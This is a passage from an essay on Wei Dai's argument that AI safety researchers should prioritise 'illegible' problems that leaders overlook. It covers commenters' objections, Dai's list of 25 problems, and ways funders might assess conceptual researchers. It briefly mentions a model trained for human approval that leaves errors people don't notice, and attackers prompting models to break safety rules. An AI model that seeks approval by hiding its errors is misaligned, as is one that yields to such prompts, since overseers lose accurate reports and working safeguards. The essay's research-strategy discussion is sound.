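Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back when they can see an unsolved problem. One commenter doubted that they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competitive pressure to make companies release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

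Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced by problems that would delay a release. His examples were an AI system that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists build bioweapons. This is a fair defence of his claim that solving some problems can do harm, but the revised claim covers far fewer problems than the original. It also weakens the other half of his argument, because if leaders will release a system despite knowing about a problem, explaining the problem to them is much less valuable than solving it.

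Much depends on what sets the release date. In the example above, suppose competition forces a release after three and a half years, regardless of what anyone knows by then. Solving the known problem in three years instead of four then does no harm, and it means the problem is solved before the release. One commenter thought Carlsmith's new job was a case like this. Carlsmith might help write the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, and the commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because the document was poor. On this view, equally dangerous systems would arrive just as soon without him, but with worse instructions.

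Wentworth was also suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others might respond badly. Dai answered that many people in AI safety already accept a similar argument against making AI more capable, since a capable system does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought that building a dangerous thing was a more direct way to cause harm. His own worry was that people often solve a legible problem in a way that makes illegible ones worse, and he gave the example of training models on human ratings of their answers. Bowkis and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which training a model to win approval tends to leave the errors that people don't notice.

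Work on a legible problem can also have benefits that Dai's simple version leaves out. He acknowledged a reply, which he attributed to Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. He responded by asking whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter added that research showing that defences keep failing can make leaders more cautious. For example, publishing evidence that attackers can always prompt a model to break its safety rules would give leaders a reason to wait.

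Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Dai said. When leaders only half understand a problem, trying to solve it may be a good way to explain it, since a failed solution can show why the problem is hard. A problem that is legible to one audience may also not be legible to another. One commenter thought that researchers who work on current models already follow Dai's reasoning, but believe that many engineering problems are still obscure to executives and policymakers, while Dai looks mostly to philosophy for obscure problems. If so, they disagree with him about what leaders know, which someone could check by asking leaders.

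### Twenty-five attempts

Dai's post contained no examples of illegible problems, and several readers asked for some. He first replied that this was hard, because most readers would fail to understand a real example or would dismiss it. A few days later he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025), which lists 25 problems in four groups:

- philosophical problems, such as how to make decisions and what makes a moral claim true
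- faults in particular ideas, including utilitarianism and UDT, the decision theory in Demski's paper
- dangers that come from human nature, for example that AI may give people power that corrupts them
- strategic problems, such as the possibility that a short pause in AI development is worth surprisingly little compared with a long one.

The list is a useful test of whether explanation works, because Dai had been explaining some of these problems for years. He says some have become more legible, perhaps partly because of him, while others remain largely illegible to many important groups. He found it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about making them all legible, even with the greatest plausible effort.

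Other evidence is also mixed. Christiano acknowledged some of the faults Dai had found in his plan for training advanced AI and suggested solutions, but Dai isn't convinced they work. After reading the post on legibility, Ord agreed that explaining such problems was "robustly high value". But Dai had published a list of problems for philosophers six years earlier, and he knew of no concrete work that had come of it, though a few told him it was helpful. He considered his limited reach beyond LessWrong the main weakness of his approach. He has since discussed illegible problems in *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI.

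Forethought's summary of the interview describes illegible problems as "crucially important issues that aren't on almost anyone's radar". In the original post, a problem counted as illegible because leaders might overlook it. The summary makes importance part of the definition, and so assumes what sceptics question.

One sceptic skimmed Dai's list and divided it into problems that were already clear and compelling, and very esoteric ones that could wait until people had built an AI system that accepts correction. The sceptic hadn't noticed any problem moving from the second group to the first. The list also includes the study of how philosophy works, which another reader had earlier called "hopelessly broad" in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing it.

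Dai objected to the sceptic's view that the philosophical problems could wait, pointing out that human morality can be frightening because people competing for status may push moral ideas to extremes. The sceptic understood this concern and added that the public might pressure whoever controlled a correctable AI system into replacing right answers with wrong ones. But the sceptic thought this problem was probably easier to solve than Dai assumed, and proposed a way to choose competent philosophers and protect them from public pressure.

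Here explanation seems to have worked, but the two still disagreed about urgency. Dai's definition of a legible problem mostly excludes this case, because it assumes that leaders who understand a problem will hold back. A leader could follow his reasoning perfectly and decide, perhaps rightly, that the problem can wait. More explanation won't necessarily change that decision.

Another commenter listed four reasons a problem might be illegible. It might affect only future systems, take many steps to understand, depend on rejecting a common assumption, or be emotionally or politically inconvenient. Distillation helps most when a problem takes many steps to understand. It can expose the assumption, though readers may want to keep it. It can't do much about inconvenience, because people who would lose money by accepting a conclusion have a reason to reject it, however well they understand it.

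### Work that nobody can correct

One reader, who had given up a large part of their potential income to work on obscure problems, complained that legible ones got more funding. But they also asked how anyone could know who was producing something worthwhile on illegible problems and who was wasting their time. They said that being unable to tell is "exactly what makes a problem illegible."

Exempting illegible work from normal standards could let serious flaws go unnoticed. Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof because the theorem was exact enough to test. A vaguer theory with an equally bad flaw could have attracted money and followers for years. Nguyen's warning about ideas that feel clear doesn't justify trusting vague theories. The exemption would also attract people whose work was rightly rejected, since anyone who is rejected can say that the reviewers didn't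 understand the work.

To tell the difference, the sceptic who had read Dai's list proposed that people record how long they have spent trying to describe how each problem could lead to catastrophe. The longer they try without success, the sceptic reasoned, the less likely the problem is to cause one.

How much people should conclude from failed attempts to explain a danger depends on how good the attempts are. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and nobody can produce a convincing story of catastrophe if it is harmless. If it is dangerous, each serious attempt has a 50% chance of producing one. After three failures, the probability that the problem is dangerous falls to 11%. But if each attempt has only a 10% chance of success, three failures lower it only to 42%. For a problem that needs difficult philosophy, 10% is probably closer to the truth, so people shouldn't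 give up after a few tries. They should still become somewhat more doubtful after each failure, because the lack of a clear story is some evidence that the problem is harmless.

Obscurity isn't a sign of importance either. The sceptic suspected that legible problems tend to be the important ones, and worried that Dai's post would lead scarce researchers into "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai's argument gives researchers a reason to look among neglected problems, but no way to identify which of those problems are real.

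### Trust, records and explanation afterwards

A funder could make small grants without requiring a clear plan. Paying twenty people $25,000 each to think for three months would cost $500,000, as much as Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI. The MATS mentor has tried something similar, choosing trainees who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce anything. Small grants limit how much the funder can lose on any one person. But after three months the funder still has to decide whose grant to renew, and a researcher who has made deep progress may look much like one who has made none.

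Judging researchers by their record gives the funder more evidence. Employers already do this when they rely on the opinions of people who have worked with a candidate. The employers MATS interviewed wanted mentors to write standard assessments of qualities such as independence and research taste (the ability to pick promising questions). Ordinary academic references were little help because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

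Judging people by their record has its own biases. It favours those who already know someone trusted, and the shortage of senior researchers limits how many newcomers can get to know one. Some employers wanted four-week trials so that they could try out four or five times as many people, while others found that even three months was often too short to identify truly independent researchers. A short trial would be particularly hard on someone doing conceptual work, who might spend four weeks discovering that the original question was confused.

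Conceptual researchers also have less of a track record to judge. Funders can check a forecaster's predictions against what happened, but nobody can yet check most claims about future AI systems. Funders could look instead at how a researcher handles criticism. For example, Wentworth conceded that he had overstated what his Telephone Theorem proved, and anyone can see this without being able to assess the rest of his theory. His concession is some reason to expect that he would admit the theory was wrong if someone showed him that it was, though it doesn't show that the theory is right.

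Dai suggests a remedy that doesn't require anyone to pick researchers. Decision-makers should realise that there are probably important safety problems that neither they nor their advisers understand, so acting only on the ones they do understand is very risky. This is good advice for anyone about to make an irreversible decision. But it applies equally well before and after any particular problem has been solved, so leaders also need a way to decide when they have looked hard enough for unknown problems.

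It may be most promising to ask for legibility at the end of a project instead of the beginning. A funder could pay someone to explore an obscure problem, then pay a distiller to explain what came of it, so that a bad writer with a good idea isn't at a disadvantage. Before renewing the grant, the funder would ask whether the distiller could state a claim, say what would count against it, and describe what a developer should do differently if it were true. An honest account of a failed attempt could also earn a renewal, because otherwise researchers would again choose projects they were sure they could explain. If the distiller can't find a claim, the funder should try a second one before giving up on the researcher, because the fault may lie in the explanation. Soares spent about 36 hours questioning Wentworth and still couldn't tell whether the theory or the explanation was at fault.
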